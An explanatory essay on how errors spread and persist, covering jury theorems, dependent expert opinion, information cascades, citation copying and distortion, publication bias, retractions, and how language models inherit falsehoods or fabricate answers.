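Suppose that the evidence is sound in three trials out of four and misleading in the fourth. Each juror is right with probability 0.7 when the evidence is sound and 0.3 when it is misleading. The average juror is still right 60 percent of the time (0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.6). But a very large jury is right only 75 percent of the time, because it almost always reaches the correct verdict when the evidence is sound and the wrong one when it is misleading. Adding more jurors can't raise that figure.

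Considering only trials with the same evidence does not rescue Condorcet's conclusion. Within that group, the jurors' remaining errors may well be independent, but when the evidence is misleading, the jurors are no longer right more than half the time, which the theorem also requires. The encyclopedia calls this a fundamental tension between independence and competence, and concludes that even enormous groups stay fallible.

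### Does a follower's opinion add anything?

Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks whether a layperson facing two disagreeing experts should side with the one whom more experts support. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. To find out what a follower Y adds to the guru X, he splits the likelihood ratio for their joint opinion in two:

P(X and Y affirm p | p true) / P(X and Y affirm p | p false) = [P(X affirms p | p true) / P(X affirms p | p false)] × [P(Y affirms p | X affirms p, p true) / P(Y affirms p | X affirms p, p false)]

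The first factor is what X's opinion is worth alone. For a blind follower, both probabilities in the second factor are 1, so they cancel. They also cancel if Y follows X only 80 or 40 percent of the time, as long as Y is just as likely to follow X when X is wrong as when X is right. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". As Alexandra (2014) puts the argument, treating the follower's word as a further reason in effect counts the same evidence twice.

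Y's agreement with X adds evidence only if Y is more likely to agree when X is right than when X is wrong. Y might have seen the event separately, or might have listened to X's reasons and looked for flaws in them. Goldman thinks scientists often check each other's reasoning this way, so the number who agree can count as evidence. But a small group can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable and more independent. If creationists outnumbered evolutionary scientists, he would not advise a layperson to side with the creationists.

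Readers often don't know how their sources are related. John Pollock suggested to Goldman that we may then presume experts' opinions are independent of one another, unless we have evidence against it. Goldman replied that this presumption is doubtful because people in the same field very commonly share influences, directly or indirectly. His reply seems right for web pages too, since copying a page takes seconds and checking its claims may take days.

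Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, rejects Goldman's principle that dependent opinions add nothing. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, explain the objection with an example about weather forecasts. If sensible people who know a forecaster's record rely on that forecaster, their reliance is a reason to believe the forecast. They can be good judges of meteorologists even if they are bad at meteorology themselves. Jennifer Lackey similarly distinguishes followers who simply parrot a source from those who assess its reliability and watch for reasons to doubt it. She thinks the second group's opinions add support even when they rest entirely on the source.

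For example, suppose that X is equally likely to be a competent source or a worthless one. A competent source affirms p with probability 0.8 if p is true and 0.4 if p is false, while a worthless one affirms p with probability 0.6 either way. X's affirmation then has a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.5 = 1.4. Suppose also that Y knows X's record and repeats a competent source with probability 0.9 and a worthless one with probability 0.3, but never checks p. If Y repeats X's affirmation, this raises the ratio to (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.3) = 0.45/0.27, or about 1.67.

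Coady and Lackey are right that choosing whom to follow can carry information. But in this example the ratio cannot exceed 2, however many followers X has, because the followers can at most convince us that X is competent. Five independent sources of that quality give a ratio of 32.

Barnett reconciles most of this with Goldman's view by asking what we could have predicted before anyone answered. When Chad copies Beth's answer, we learn that he considers her reliable, unless we already knew that, in which case we learn nothing new. His good opinion of Beth would have supported her answer just as well if he had missed the exam. A link from one website to another, which search engines treat as a sign of reliability, is also evidence of someone's judgment about a source, and that judgment may or may not rest on any knowledge of the facts.

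### How careful people can agree on a mistake

In an information cascade, people ignore their own evidence because the choices of those before them seem to outweigh it. Suppose five guidebook editors, one after another, have to print the year a bridge opened, which is equally likely to be 1887 or 1889. Each editor finds one private clue, which points to the right year with probability 0.7. The editors can see what earlier guidebooks printed but not the clues behind it, and they follow their own clue if the evidence is evenly balanced. The clues point, in order, to 1887, 1887, 1889, 1889 and 1889.

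1. The first editor follows the clue and prints 1887.
2. The second editor's clue agrees with the first guidebook, so this editor also prints 1887.
3. The third editor can work out that both earlier clues pointed to 1887, which gives odds of (0.7/0.3)², or about 5.4 to 1. The third clue points the other way and lowers the odds to about 2.3 to 1, still in favor of 1887. The editor prints 1887.
4. The fourth editor realizes that the third would have printed 1887 whatever the third clue was, so the third guidebook adds no information. The fourth is therefore in the same position as the third and prints 1887.
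5. The fifth editor reasons in the same way and prints 1887.

All five guidebooks agree on 1887, but three of the five clues favor 1889. Someone who saw all five clues would give 1889 a 70 percent probability. Later editors will keep printing 1887, so even a reader with a hundred guidebooks gets the information from only two clues.

A wrong cascade starts when two successive editors both have misleading clues, which has a probability of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, compared with 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 for a right one. If the first two editors disagree, their choices cancel out and the next two face the same odds. About 16 percent of cascades therefore settle on the wrong year, since 0.09/(0.09 + 0.49) ≈ 0.16. If 101 editors had each printed the year their own clue suggested, the majority would be wrong less than once in ten thousand times.

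The third editor in this example weighs the evidence and defers for good reasons, as Lackey requires, but the resulting guidebook still adds no new evidence, because anyone who had seen the first two could have predicted it. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2024) note in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a review of thirty years of research, that cascades can block learning completely and that mass behavior can be fragile. In the example, an opening-day newspaper report that favored 1889 by 9 to 1 would outweigh all hundred guidebooks. The editors could have avoided the problem by printing their clues along with the year.

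### Inferring copying from shared mistakes

Texts rarely include a record of what they were copied from, but their mistakes often reveal it. Scholars who reconstruct ancient works from handwritten copies have relied on this since the nineteenth century. If two manuscripts share a peculiar mistake, one was probably copied from the other, or both were copied from a manuscript that contained it. A shared correct reading is weaker evidence of such a link, because both scribes may simply have preserved the original.

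The *Discourses* of the Stoic philosopher Epictetus are a famous example. A stain has made several words illegible in a medieval manuscript now in the Bodleian Library in Oxford. The other known manuscripts have a gap in the same place, which shows that they all descend from the stained one. An editor trying to recover the original text can therefore treat all the manuscripts as one source.

Some shared mistakes are stronger evidence than others that texts share a source. Two scribes can easily misspell the same difficult name, but they are unlikely to invent the same false sentence. Critics therefore look for mistakes that two people would rarely make independently. The same reasoning applies when several scientific papers cite an earlier paper with the same misprint.

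In 2009 the computer scientists Xin Luna Dong, Laure Berti-Equille and Divesh Srivastava turned this idea into an algorithm for combining databases that contradict each other. It is a truth-discovery algorithm, meaning one that tries to work out which of several conflicting values is correct. In a made-up example, five websites give the opening years of four bridges, and a visitor has checked three of the years against reliable plaques.

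| Bridge | Site A | Site B | Site C | Site D | Site E | Plaque |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abbey | 1875 | 1875 | 1875 | 1875 | 1875 | 1875 |
| Mill | 1902 | 1902 | 1911 | 1911 | 1911 | 1902 |
| Station | 1868 | 1886 | 1853 | 1853 | 1853 | 1868 |
| Castle | 1893 | 1893 | 1898 | 1898 | 1898 | none |

A majority vote gets the Mill and Station bridges wrong, so we have little reason to trust its answer of 1898 for the Castle bridge. To test for copying, suppose that a site gets one year in five wrong, that there are ten equally likely wrong years for each bridge, and that a copying site takes 80 percent of its entries from the other site.

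Suppose two sites working independently each give the right year with probability 0.8, and their errors are spread evenly over ten wrong years. Suppose also that a site that copies takes each year from the other site with probability 0.8 and otherwise works independently. Both sites give the right year with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 if they are independent and 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.768 if one copies the other, so a shared right answer favors copying by a factor of only 1.2. They give the same wrong year with probability 0.2 × 0.2/10 = 0.004 if they are independent and 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.004, or about 0.161, if one copies the other, so each shared mistake favors copying by a factor of about 40. A disagreement is only a fifth as likely with copying as without it.

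On the bridges with plaques, sites C and D share one right answer and two wrong ones, which favors copying by 1.2 × 40 × 40, or roughly 1,900 to 1. Sites A and B share two right answers and disagree once, which gives 1.2 × 1.2 × 0.2, or about 0.3, and is evidence against copying. For the Castle bridge, C, D and E together therefore count as little more than one vote. A and B count as two votes and have better records, so 1893 is the better answer.

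The factor of 40 assumes that no wrong year is much more likely than the others. If half of all mistakes about the Mill bridge gave 1911, perhaps because visitors mistook a repair date on the bridge for the right one, sharing that mistake would favor copying by a factor of only about 8.

Without plaques, the algorithm has to estimate the correct values and the copying together. It starts with a provisional answer for each item and uses those answers to estimate how accurate each source is and which sources copy. It then gives copied values less weight, recalculates the answers, and repeats these steps until the results stop changing. This can fail if copied mistakes dominate the first round. Comparing texts also cannot expose a mistake that all of them share, such as the same wrong year for the Abbey bridge on every site.

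### Scattered and shared errors

Suppose that forty of a hundred independent texts give the right year for a bridge, and the other sixty are wrong. If the sixty mistakes are spread evenly over twelve years, each wrong year appears in only five texts, and the right year is easily the most common. If all sixty texts give the same wrong year, that year is more common than the right one, by sixty texts to forty, even though the proportion of wrong texts is the same.

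The same is true of measurements. If a hundred chemists measure the boiling point of ethanol and each is typically off by half a degree, some too high and some too low, the errors largely cancel and the average is typically off by about a twentieth of a degree. But if all their thermometers came from a batch that reads two degrees too high, the average will also be two degrees too high, because the shared error doesn't cancel. Repeating the measurement a thousand times with the same batch makes the answer more precise but no more accurate. A single reading with a thermometer from another maker would be more likely to reveal the fault. Agreement among language models trained on overlapping text can mislead in the same way.

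## How errors enter and stay in the human record

In *Sociobiology* (1975), the biologist Edward O. Wilson cites a pair of articles by W. D. Hamilton but gets one word of their title wrong. Anyone who looked up the articles would have seen the correct title. In 1983 Broadus examined 148 later papers that cited both Wilson's book and Hamilton's articles, and found the wrong title in 34 of them, or 23 percent. Others may have copied the reference from a list with the correct title, which this comparison cannot detect.

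Broadus doubted that these writers meant to deceive. *Leprechaun Hunting & Citogenesis*, a web page that collects academic myths, explains that they generally hadn't padded their lists with other references to Hamilton, as someone faking scholarship might have done.

### From repeated misprints to unread papers

Simkin and Roychowdhury, in *Read before you cite!* (2002), used misprints to estimate how often references are copied. A shared mistake points to copying, as it does in ancient manuscripts, because a four-digit page number can go wrong in about 10,000 ways. By late 2002, a 1973 physics paper by Kosterlitz and Thouless had 4,301 citations. Of these, 196 contained a misprint, but there were only 45 different misprints, and one wrong page number appeared 78 times. So 151 of the misprinted citations repeated an earlier mistake.

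Simkin and Roychowdhury extend their result from misprints to all references by assuming that people copy a misprinted reference as often as a correct one. Each of the 45 misprints led to 151/45, or about 3.4, copies on average. If every reference taken from the original also leads to 3.4 copies, then 1/(1 + 3.4), or about 23 percent, of all references come from the original. In *Theory of citing* (2011), they apply a refined version of this calculation to twelve famous papers and get estimates from 11 to 58 percent. Pooling all twelve gives an estimate of about 18 percent, and the true figure is very probably below 34 percent. They conclude that only about a fifth of the people who cite a paper have read it.

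That conclusion goes beyond the data. A physicist may have read the Kosterlitz–Thouless paper years ago and copied the reference from a colleague's list. Simkin and Roychowdhury admit that non-reading "cannot be rigorously proved", but argue that, before the internet, copying a reference saved no effort for someone who had the original. They also argue that anyone who found the paper through a faulty reference would probably have noticed the fault. These arguments don't cover people who had read the paper but no longer had it in front of them. The 2002 paper also uses "reader" for anyone who consulted the original or a trusted database when compiling the reference. The estimate is therefore evidence of where references come from, and much weaker evidence of what people have read.

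Other objections matter less. Some authors repeated their own misprints, and allowing for this raises the simple estimate for the Kosterlitz–Thouless paper from 23 to 29 percent. The citation database introduced 16 of the 88 misprints that Simkin and Roychowdhury checked against the printed articles. Some mistakes are more likely than others, but a single mistake would have to account for about 40 percent of all misprints to appear 78 times by coincidence.

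For someone relying on a citation, the more important question is whether the cited paper supports the claim. *Leprechaun Hunting & Citogenesis* reports that Pavlovic and colleagues checked this in 2020 for 4,912 citations of thirteen much-cited Mayo Clinic articles. About 15 percent of the citing papers contained at least one inaccurate citation. The most common fault was crediting an article with findings it doesn't contain. In about a fifth of the inaccurate citations, the writers seemed to have copied the inaccuracy from an earlier paper.

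### How citations can strengthen a weak claim

*How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (Greenberg, 2009) traces one claim through the medical literature. The claim concerns inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. Many papers state that patients' muscle fibers produce β amyloid, the protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, and that this protein injures the fibers. Greenberg collected the 242 English-language papers in the PubMed database that addressed the claim. He classified their 675 citations about it as supportive, neutral or critical, and a colleague checked 17 percent of the papers.

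Ten of the papers reported experiments that bore directly on the claim. Four supported it, but they all came from one laboratory, and two of them probably described mostly the same data. The other six weakened or contradicted the claim. Three of those six came from independent laboratories, which together examined 35 patients. The laboratories found no affected muscle fibers in 28 patients and five or fewer in each of the other seven, although a typical biopsy section contains thousands of fibers.

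Later writers largely ignored the critical results. The four supportive papers received 94 percent of the 214 citations to these experiments, and the six critical papers received the other 6 percent. Rivalry between laboratories can't fully explain this, because two of the neglected papers came from the same laboratory as the supportive ones. No paper in the network tried to refute the critical results.

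Review articles, which report no new data, did much to spread the claim. Greenberg counted citation paths, which are chains of papers in which each cites the next for the claim. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations grew sevenfold, to 636, while supportive paths grew 777-fold, to 220,553. The critical view had 28 paths. Four reviews by a single research group lay on 95 percent of all paths, so a reader who followed references back would nearly always pass through that group's account of the evidence.

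Writers also stated the claim more strongly as they repeated it. One paper had suggested that amyloid deposits "may represent early changes" in the disease, and a later one cited it when stating as fact that the deposits come before other damage. Another paper had found no amyloid in three of five patients and only a few affected fibers in the other two, yet three later papers cited it as confirmation. Greenberg also found biased or invented support in eight of the nine funded grant proposals he obtained from the US National Institutes of Health.

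Greenberg also ranked the papers by a method like those search engines use to find authoritative web pages from their links. All ten of the most authoritative papers supported the claim. He then altered the network so that every supportive statement also cited comparable critical evidence available at the time, and five of the six neglected papers became authorities. His study shows that hundreds of citations can rest largely on one laboratory's measurements, and that ranking papers by citations can hide evidence against a claim. It doesn't settle whether this claim is true, because he did no experiments on muscle.

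Sometimes the original source is accurate and later writers exaggerate its findings. In 1980 Jane Porter and Hershel Jick published a five-sentence letter in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They had reviewed the files of 39,946 hospital patients, of whom 11,882 had received at least one narcotic. They found four reasonably well documented cases of addiction among patients with no history of it, and concluded that addiction was rare in such patients.

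Leung, Macdonald and colleagues (2017), in *A 1980 Letter on the Risk of Opioid Addiction*, found 608 citations of Porter and Jick's letter up to March 2017. Eleven other letters the journal printed around the same time had a median of 11 citations. Two reviewers independently judged how each citing paper presented the letter. In 439 papers (72 percent), the authors used it as evidence that addiction was rare in patients treated with opioids, and in 491 (81 percent), they didn't mention that the patients were in the hospital when they received the drugs. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *A cautionary tale* quotes a 1998 paper that called pain patients with no history of abuse "literally at no risk for addiction".

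Porter and Jick's files could not support that claim. Jick later told the *New York Times* that they hadn't followed the patients after discharge. The files would therefore have shown the same four cases even if thousands of people had become addicted to pills they took at home. Someone who looked up the letter would have seen that it concerned hospital patients, but until 2010 that meant finding a printed copy.

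Leung and colleagues believe that these citations contributed to the North American opioid crisis by easing doctors' worries about prescribing. The timing fits, since citations increased sharply after OxyContin, a long-acting form of oxycodone, came on the market in 1995. But the drug's marketing could also have caused this increase. In *Limited evidence, faulty reasoning, and potential for a global opioid crisis*, Becker and Fiellin (2017) think the letter alone is unlikely to have had a profound effect on medical care. They see it as one example of how drug companies and others used weak evidence.

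A claim can also spread through the literature with hardly any data behind it. "Pseudoaddiction", a term from 1989, is the idea that patients who seem addicted to opioids may really need more pain relief. *Pseudoaddiction* (Greene and Chambers, 2015) found 224 articles that had discussed the idea by 2014. Only 18 of them added to it or questioned it, using anecdotes or theory, and none tested it empirically.

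### Citations that lead back to Wikipedia

The references for a false claim can also form a circle. The webcomic xkcd's *Citogenesis* gave this process its name and describes it in four steps:

1. Someone types an invented fact into Wikipedia.
2. A writer in a hurry looks up the subject on Wikipedia and repeats the fact in an article.
3. Readers of Wikipedia question the fact. An editor searches the web, finds the article and adds it as a source.
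4. Other writers see that the fact has a source and repeat it, which creates more sources.

Eric Randall described an example in the *New Yorker* in 2014. In July 2008 a seventeen-year-old student, Dylan Breves, edited Wikipedia's article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, to say that it was also known as the Brazilian aardvark. He had made up the name as a joke. Newspapers and a book from a university press later used it. In 2014 the Wikipedia article still contained the name and now cited a 2010 article in the *Telegraph* as evidence.

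If the newspaper took the claim from Wikipedia, the footnote adds no evidence, even if the editor in step 3 added it in good faith. Checking the footnote won't reveal the problem, because the newspaper does contain the claim. But Wikipedia keeps old versions of its articles, so a reader can see whether the claim appeared there before the newspaper published it.

Repetition made Breves's sentence truer, because it was about what people call the animal, and after a few years some people did call it a Brazilian aardvark. Repetition could not do this for the claim that Alan MacMasters invented the toaster, which was about a past event.

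### Negative results that nobody sees

Even if every author reads the sources and describes them accurately, the literature can mislead when some results never appear in it. Researchers are less likely to write up a study that found no effect, and journals are less likely to accept one. *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (Nissen, Magidson and colleagues, 2016) models how this affects a scientific community's beliefs.

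In their model, researchers test one claim again and again. If the claim is false, each study still supports it with probability α. If the claim is true, each study misses this with probability β. Journals publish every positive result but only a fraction ρ of the negative ones. The share of published studies that are positive is then

α / (α + (1 − α)ρ) if the claim is false

(1 − β) / ((1 − β) + βρ) if the claim is true

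Suppose α is 5 percent, that studies detect a true effect 80 percent of the time (so β is 20 percent), and that journals publish 5 percent of negative results. The table shows what happens to 2,000 studies.

| | Claim is false | Claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| Positive studies, all published | 100 | 1,600 |
| Negative studies | 1,900 | 400 |
| Negative studies that journals publish | 95 | 20 |
| Positive share of published studies | 51% | 99% |

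Only one in twenty studies supports the false claim, but more than half of the published ones do. Even if the researchers all worked honestly and independently, selective publication distorts the evidence that readers see.

Nissen and colleagues assume that readers don't correct for this filter. Such a reader multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.8/0.05 = 16 for each positive study and by 0.2/0.95, or about 0.21, for each negative one. Twenty published studies of the false claim would typically include about ten of each. If the reader began with even odds, ten of each would raise them to roughly 190,000 to 1 in favor of the claim.

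A reader who knew the publication rates would see the same twenty papers as overwhelming evidence against the claim. A published study has a 99 percent chance of being positive if the claim is true and a 51 percent chance if it is false, so each positive study should multiply the odds that the claim is true by only about 1.9. Each negative study should divide them by about 39, because negative papers would be very rare if the claim were true. But researchers usually can't tell how many negative results are missing.

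In the model, the community accepts a claim as fact once its probability passes a threshold, such as 99.9 percent. Raising the threshold does little good when too few negative results are published. With the error rates in the example, if journals publish less than about 9 percent of negative results, the average published study makes a false claim look more likely, so waiting for more papers doesn't help. The problem gets worse if researchers try several analyses and report one that gives a positive result. If this raises the real rate of false positives to 25 percent while readers still assume 5 percent, the community can accept false claims even when journals publish every negative result.

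Actual publication rates can be close to these levels. Nissen and colleagues cite a 2008 analysis of 74 antidepressant studies registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. Researchers had published 37 of the 38 positive studies. Of the 24 negative ones, they had published only three as negative and another five as positive. This count was possible because the register listed studies that a search of the journals would have missed.

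Science may recover from a false claim because negative results become more surprising, and so easier to publish, once most people believe it. When Nissen and colleagues let the publication rate for negative results rise with belief in the claim, the community in their model accepted far fewer false claims in many scenarios. Something like this seems to have happened in evolutionary ecology. The first papers on whether symmetrical animals are more attractive or mate more successfully all reported strong effects, but a growing share of later papers found none.

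### Citing papers after their retraction

A journal that finds a paper unreliable can retract it, which means formally withdrawing it but usually leaving it online with a notice. *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* (Mohasel Arjomandi, 2026) reports that the Retraction Watch database listed 62,735 retracted papers at the end of October 2026. It also compares citations of 11,788 papers retracted between 2000 and 2021 with citations of other papers from the same journals and years. The retracted papers received about 1.3 times as many citations as the comparison papers before retraction, 0.66 times as many in the year after it, and 0.47 times as many in the second year. Retraction therefore seems to reduce citations substantially, but authors still cited the average retracted paper about twice in the second year.

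Few of those citations are likely to be warnings. Mohasel Arjomandi cites a 2021 study by Hsiao and Schneider, which found that only 5.4 percent of the passages citing retracted papers after retraction mentioned the retraction.

Estimates of how often retracted papers continue to be cited depend on which citations are counted. In *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, Gracia (2026) took a random sample of papers retracted at least two years earlier and found that 212 of 397 (53 percent) had at least one citation from a work published a year or more after the retraction. The median paper had one such citation, while one paper had 637. *Retractions of publications on central nervous system tumors* gives a higher figure, 462 of 515 papers (90 percent), but it includes citations made soon after retraction, when some of the citing papers may already have been in press. In that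 field, 182 papers received more citations after retraction than before, but this may be less serious than it sounds, because a paper that is retracted quickly has little time to be cited beforehand.

Missing notices probably explain only part of this. *Integrity in Radiation Oncology Research* found a watermark on 93.5 percent of the retracted papers it examined, and OpenAlex, the free database Gracia used, marked 392 of the 397 papers in the sample as retracted. A writer who copies a reference from an older paper or works from a saved copy never sees the notice. Chatbots can also use retracted papers.

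Corrections to laws also fail to reach many copies. The French text of a 2002 European Union directive required employers to keep certain records for at least one year. An official correction changed this to two years, but the original wording still circulates. Gracia searched French and Italian web pages for 1,764 passages that the EU had corrected, and found at least 124 in their uncorrected form. Of those copies, 91 percent were on websites outside the EU's control. The count relies on an AI model's reading of the pages, and Gracia co-founded a company that develops tools for this kind of checking. Still, the finding illustrates a general problem with corrections, which is that a publisher can't change other people's copies.

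### How well correction works

Correction works better for well-known findings. *Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?* (2025) compares retracted papers with similar unretracted ones. The more citations a paper had before retraction, the more citations it lost afterward. Retractions of highly cited papers also attracted more attention online. This is encouraging because a well-known mistake can mislead more people. An obscure paper may do less damage, but its readers are less likely to have heard that it was wrong.

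A retraction can also reduce citations to other papers. Research that Mohasel Arjomandi cites found that related articles lose 5 to 10 percent of their citations after a retraction. *Retracted Randomized Clinical Trials From Superretractors and Top-Cited Scientists With Multiple Retractions* cites an earlier analysis, which found that a scientist's other papers lose about 10 percent, or 20 percent if the retraction involved misconduct. These losses may reflect healthy caution, but they can also hurt sound papers.

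Retractions often come years after publication, though journals have recently issued many more of them. Mohasel Arjomandi counts 13,210 papers with a first retraction notice dated 2023, more than in any earlier year. Many came from paper mills, businesses that sell fake research papers, and retractions for that reason rose from 246 in 2020 to 6,782 in 2023. The increase shows that journals are catching more bad papers, but not what fraction they catch. *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing* reports a 2023 study of more than 17,000 publications criticized on PubPeer, a website where scientists post criticisms of published papers. Only 21.5 percent had received a correction. Not every criticism is right, so some of these publications didn't need one, but nobody knows how many.

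Software can help editors decide which papers to check. The Feet of Clay Detector, for example, flags papers that cite retracted work. Mohasel Arjomandi tested this signal on 10.5 million biomedical papers, using only retractions known by January 2024 to predict which other papers journals would retract by October 2026. Papers that cited retracted work had about three times the odds of later retraction, compared with other papers from the same journal and year. But 84 percent of the papers that journals later retracted had cited no retracted work, so the tool would have missed them.

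Wikipedia's long-lived hoaxes don't show how fast it usually corrects mistakes. The MacMasters story lasted ten years and the Brazilian aardvark at least six, but people write about such hoaxes because they lasted. They rarely write about an invented fact that an editor deletes after five minutes.

Readers can also abandon a claim before any official correction. In 2017, Leung and colleagues found that authors had become much less likely in recent years to cite Porter and Jick's letter approvingly. The *New England Journal of Medicine* added a warning to the letter only after that analysis, 37 years after printing it. By then, many doctors had seen for themselves how often their patients became addicted.

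Journals have yet to act on other papers about opioids. *Roth et al Letter to JAMA* (2026), reproduced by Retraction Watch, asks a journal to act on an article about oxycodone. The article advises that patients taking up to 60 milligrams a day can stop without tapering, which would predictably cause severe withdrawal, according to the letter. The article has hundreds of citations, and at least two clinical guidelines refer to it.

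## How language models learn false beliefs from their training text

A language model can give a false answer because its training text contains that answer, or because the model makes one up. A model that names Alan MacMasters as the inventor of the electric toaster is repeating what an encyclopedia and more than a dozen books stated. This is an inherited falsehood, which researchers call an imitative falsehood.

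A fabrication, often called a hallucination, is a made-up answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered July 3, June 15 and January 1. His birthday is in the autumn, and probably no text gives any of those dates as his birthday.

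Repeating a question, or putting it to another model, can often expose a fabrication, because the made-up details vary. When Kalai and colleagues asked three popular models for the title of Kalai's dissertation, they got three different wrong titles, with the years 2002, 2005 and 2007. (He finished it in 2001.) The same check may not expose a falsehood learned from training text, because a model may give the same false answer every time, and so may other models that learned from the same texts.

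### Why true training text does not prevent fabrication

Kalai and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a language model would produce errors even if every sentence in its training text were true. Their proof links generating statements to the easier task of classifying them as valid or erroneous.

Take all the plausible statements of one kind, such as birthdays written in a fixed format. Let V be the number of valid ones and E the number of false ones. Any language model can serve as a sorter if we accept a statement when the model gives it a probability above 1/E and reject it otherwise. We then test the sorter on a mixture, half of it valid statements drawn as they occur in the text and half random errors. The two error rates obey

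model's error rate ≥ 2 × sorter's error rate − V/E − δ

The sorter can fail in two ways. If it accepts a false statement, the model gives that statement a probability above 1/E and so will sometimes generate it. If it rejects valid statements, the model gives them too little probability, at most V/E in total. The remaining probability they should have had goes to false statements, unless the model gives too much to the statements the sorter accepts. δ measures that mismatch. Ordinary training keeps δ small, because a model with a large mismatch could lower its penalty by rescaling its probabilities.

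No pattern connects a person to a birthday, so a model can learn the date only by reading it, and many birthdays appear in a corpus only once, perhaps in an obituary. Kalai and colleagues use a statistical result that goes back to Alan Turing: the share of a sample made up of items seen exactly once estimates the chance that the next item drawn will be new. If 20 percent of the birthday facts in a corpus appear exactly once, a model that has only learned to predict text should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong.

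The exact bound is that figure minus 2/364, (35 + 6 ln N)/√N and δ, where N is the number of training statements and 364 is the number of wrong dates per person. For 100 million statements, the first two terms total about 2 percentage points, which leaves a minimum error rate of about 18 percent if δ is negligible. For 10,000 statements, they total about 91 points, so the bound falls below zero and sets no minimum. The bound also assumes that the facts follow no pattern at all, which is true of few facts. A person's name, for instance, gives some clue to their birthplace.

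The proof applies to base models, which are trained only to predict text. It doesn't show that every system must fabricate. A program that looks up answers in a fixed database and otherwise returns "I don't know" never fabricates, and the bound doesn't apply to it because it isn't designed to match the frequencies of written language.

Some wrong answers come from how a model's input is split up, not from missing facts. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered two or three each time. The model receives the word as the tokens "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K" rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spells out the word and counts correctly.

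### Why models still guess

Further training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage it. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for admitting uncertainty.

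One proposal is to tell the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds some threshold t, then give one point for a correct answer, zero for "I don't know", and subtract t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. With a threshold of 90 percent, a mistake loses nine points. A model that is 95 percent sure would average 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points by answering, so it should answer. A model that is 80 percent sure would lose one point on average, so it should say that it doesn't know.

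*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test that does penalize guessing. The test comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, and has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, drawn from authoritative academic and industry sources. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined or answered only in part.

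Leading models differ widely on this measure. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives November 2026 rates of 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 percent for its cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. The lowest rate in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is 4 percent, for two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort.

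A model that knows little can still have a low rate. Suppose one model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on 12 of the other 20, while another answers 20 correctly and guesses wrongly on 8 of the other 80. The first has a rate of 60 percent and the second 10 percent, though they give similar numbers of wrong answers. Artificial Analysis lists a small model, LFM3-1.7B, with the third-lowest rate, 8 percent. The most accurate model, Claude Fable 5.2, answered 79 percent of the questions correctly and had a net score of 67. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, as its description suggests, the model was wrong on about 12 percent of all questions, or more than half of those it did not get right.

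The rate can change quickly between models. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that it had fallen from 92 percent to 51 percent with the release of GPT-6 Astra. The questions have changed since then, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the November one. The rate is a good guide to how readily a model answers when it should not. But it counts every wrong answer, whether the model made it up or learned it from its training text, so it doesn't measure how many of the errors were learned.

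### TruthfulQA and the effect of size

*TruthfulQA* (2021), by Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans, was an early attempt to measure the falsehoods that models learn from their training text. It asks questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. Larger models at the time generally did better on other tests, but they did worse on this one.

The result makes sense because training rewards accurate prediction of text. Lin, Hilton and Evans mention that GPT-3, a leading model of the time, failed to learn multiplication reliably from its training text. A better model of the text should make fewer such errors. But if people often write a falsehood after a certain question, a better model of the text gives that falsehood a more accurate, and possibly higher, probability. Making models larger does not by itself solve this problem.

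The finding is now mostly of historical interest because the models tested had little of the further training that developers now use. Kalai and colleagues report that several such methods, including training on people's ratings, have reduced common misconceptions and conspiracy theories in models' answers. The questions have also been public since 2021, so a model may score well today partly because they were in its training text.

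Further training has an advantage with well-known misconceptions, because the corpus usually contains the correction and raters may know it. Neither was true of the toaster hoax before 2022. A rater who looked up the inventor would have found the Wikipedia article and marked "Alan MacMasters" as correct. We should therefore not expect success with famous misconceptions to carry over to errors that nobody has noticed.

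### Training on right and wrong answers

In real training text, true statements may also be more frequent or better written than false ones, which makes it hard to tell why a model gives a true or false answer. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, removed these differences by training small models from scratch on mathematics. The main corpus contained 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation, each appearing once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. The wrong solutions contained random errors in one version of the corpus and followed a single false rule for each type of problem in another.

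Krestnikov shows that when an error can take several forms, a model can give the correct solution a higher probability than a wrong one without favoring correct solutions overall. Comparing the two probabilities is then a misleading test. Suppose a problem has twelve possible wrong answers, and the model merely reproduces the fact that half of all solutions are right. It gives the right answer a probability of 50 percent and each wrong answer about 4 percent. The right answer is twelve times as likely as any single wrong one, but only as likely as all the wrong answers combined.

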